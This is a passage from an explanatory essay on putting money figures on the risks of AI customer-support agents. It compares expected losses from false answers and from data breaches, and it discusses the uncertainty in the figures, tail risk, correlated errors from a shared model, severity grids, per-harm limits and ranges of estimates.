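False answers have a slightly higher expected loss than breaches. But about three quarters of that loss comes from the possible scandal, and its probability is the least certain number in the table. The company can count claims and check conversations, but support agents of this kind are too new for anyone to know whether a scandal happens once in 20 years or once in 40. If it is once in 40, the expected loss from false answers falls to $100,500, clearly below the loss from breaches. The ranking reverses at an annual scandal probability of about 4.5%, and no company could estimate that probability well enough to tell 4% from 5%.

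A better estimate of the error rate might show which kind of harm is worse. If 0.7% of conversations contained a serious falsehood, the same rate as critical errors at T-Tech, claims and lost customers would cost $133,000 instead of $38,000. False answers would then be worse unless the yearly chance of a scandal was below about 1 in 150.

The table leaves out the customers' own losses. The 200 who rely on a false answer lose $40,000 in total, of which the company repays $8,000. Adding the other $32,000 brings the total for false answers to $195,000. A fair comparison also has to include the losses that nobody repays to breach victims. If the larger breach cost a million people $30 each in time and money, that would add $30,000 a year to the breach total and almost restore the original gap.

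When a customer leaves, a competitor may earn the $500 that the company loses. The company should count the full $500 when it sets its own budget, but a regulator interested in total harm might count only the trouble of switching.

Employees and older software mislead customers too, so the $163,000 is also not the extra cost of using AI. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a proposal for measuring the return on AI investments, compares a company's expected losses before and after it adopts AI. At T-Tech, experts found errors in 25.9% of the older bot's conversations that they reviewed and 9.3% of the new agent's. A company that replaced such a bot might reduce its losses from false answers.

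### Objections to a single figure

The most common objection is that such totals look far more certain than they are. *Modelling cyber risk* reports that Rohan Amin, the chief information security officer at JP Morgan, described modelling a bank's loss from a cyber event as "at best, a guess". The Open Group warns against tools whose results are more precise than their inputs can support. That is a good reason to treat $163,000 as a rough figure. But a company that refuses to make an estimate still has to divide its budget between accuracy and security, and it will do so using an unwritten guess. A written estimate at least lets colleagues see how much it depends on the chance of a scandal.

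Reputation loss is easy to count twice. Eager's *Customize FAIR-MAM for Your Most Accurate Cyber Loss Data* describes an extension of FAIR that divides it into market value, customer retention and employee churn. But if the shares fall because customers leave, the first two figures partly measure the same loss. In the worked example, the $2.5 million for a scandal must exclude the loss of the 60 customers who would leave anyway.

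A related mistake is to record an uncertain reaction as certain, which overstates the loss, as the FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* points out. Treating the scandal as certain would raise the estimated loss from $125,000 to $2.5 million. Careful analysts can avoid both mistakes, so neither is a reason to abandon the method.

Rare, extreme losses are a more serious problem. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that expected loss is not enough for someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. If no year in the example has more than one breach, the worst 1% of years for breaches cost an average of $14.5 million, because a tenth of them bring the $100 million loss and the rest bring the $5 million one. The worst 1% of years for false answers cost about $2.5 million. A company with $20 million in reserve could survive a scandal but not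 the larger breach, so it might sensibly put security first even though false answers have the higher expected loss.

This argument holds only if false answers can't cause a loss of $100 million. A bot that explains refunds probably can't cause a loss that large, but one that gives thousands of people the same bad investment advice might.

The example also assumes that false answers occur at a steady rate. The Open Group's model treats its risk factors as independent, but errors from one AI model can have a common cause. Suppose one company's bot gives 2,000 unrelated false answers every year. Another company's bot gives none in nine years out of ten and 20,000 in the tenth, when an update to the AI model makes it misstate the refund rule. Both average 2,000 a year, but the second company would get many identical complaints at once, which are much more likely to become a scandal. If other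 companies used the same AI model, their errors could also surge that year.

Paté-Cornell gives the example of three storms that met off the coast of Maine and did far more damage than they would have done one after another. An analyst can allow for this by listing the bad update as a separate event with its own probability and loss. But a company may not know how many others depend on the same model, or what the provider plans to change.

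Harms to people's rights are the hardest to convert into money. New York City's chatbot suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. A landlord's FAIR analysis would include the expected fines and damages, but these would be close to zero if tenants rarely complained. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* estimates unfair treatment and harm to users' data separately, then includes their average under fines and judgments. This puts a number on the harms, but a fine depends on how well authorities enforce the law, and a tenant who is turned away is wronged even if no one enforces it. Data breaches raise the same problem, because a person whose medical history leaks may have no financial loss to claim.

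The FAIR Institute accepts measures other than money. A company could report the number of people wrongly refused a home or whose data was exposed in a breach, but then the harms would not all be on one scale.

### Grids, limits and ranges

With a severity grid, an assessor rates likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings instead of estimating losses in dollars. This is quick, and the assessor can give a violation of someone's rights a high rating without putting a price on it. But very different losses can get the same score. The routine false answers in the example are almost certain to occur and cost fairly little, so they might score 5 × 1 = 5. The $100 million breach might score 1 × 5 = 5, although its expected loss is $100,000 and that of the false answers is $38,000. Paté-Cornell objects that qualitative ratings generally ignore dependencies between events,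 so they are likely to miss errors that spread through a shared model.

A company can instead set a separate limit for each harm and never add the harms together. T-Tech required that critical errors appear in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments that experts reviewed. It could set another limit for leaks of customer data. Limits suit losses that a company could not survive and harms, such as discrimination, that it should not accept in return for savings elsewhere. The nuclear and aviation industries combine firm limits on unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks, which seems a sensible model for AI agents.

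Setting a limit still requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. T-Tech's 5% limit would allow almost 50,000 critical errors in a million conversations. The agent made far fewer critical errors than that, so the limit had little effect on the decision to use it.

Separate scores can also leave out harm to reputation. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025) scores a chatbot separately for harm to the company's system, to its users and to other people, so a low risk of leaks can't cancel out a high risk to customers. But the score for the company's system covers only confidentiality and availability, not reputation.

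Giving money estimates as ranges avoids false precision. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks by repeatedly drawing random values from experts' estimates of each risk factor. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) divides an AI failure into a chain of smaller events, each with its own distribution. That approach would be well suited to cases where an AI gives a false answer, a customer relies on it, and a claim follows.

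In the worked example, if the yearly chance of a scandal is between 1% and 10%, false answers cost the company between $63,000 and $288,000. If the breaches are between half and twice as likely as first assumed, they cost between $75,000 and $300,000. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the company can't tell which harm is worse.

The company may not need to know which risk is bigger, because it is choosing between remedies and can compare how much loss each one prevents for its price. Suppose $10,000 would pay for either regular checks that halve the number of false answers or a security measure that makes both breaches 5% less likely. At the assumed error rate, the checks would save $19,000 a year in claims and lost customers, even if they did nothing to prevent a scandal. The security measure would save between $3,750 and $15,000. The company should therefore buy the checks first,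 even if breaches are the bigger risk.
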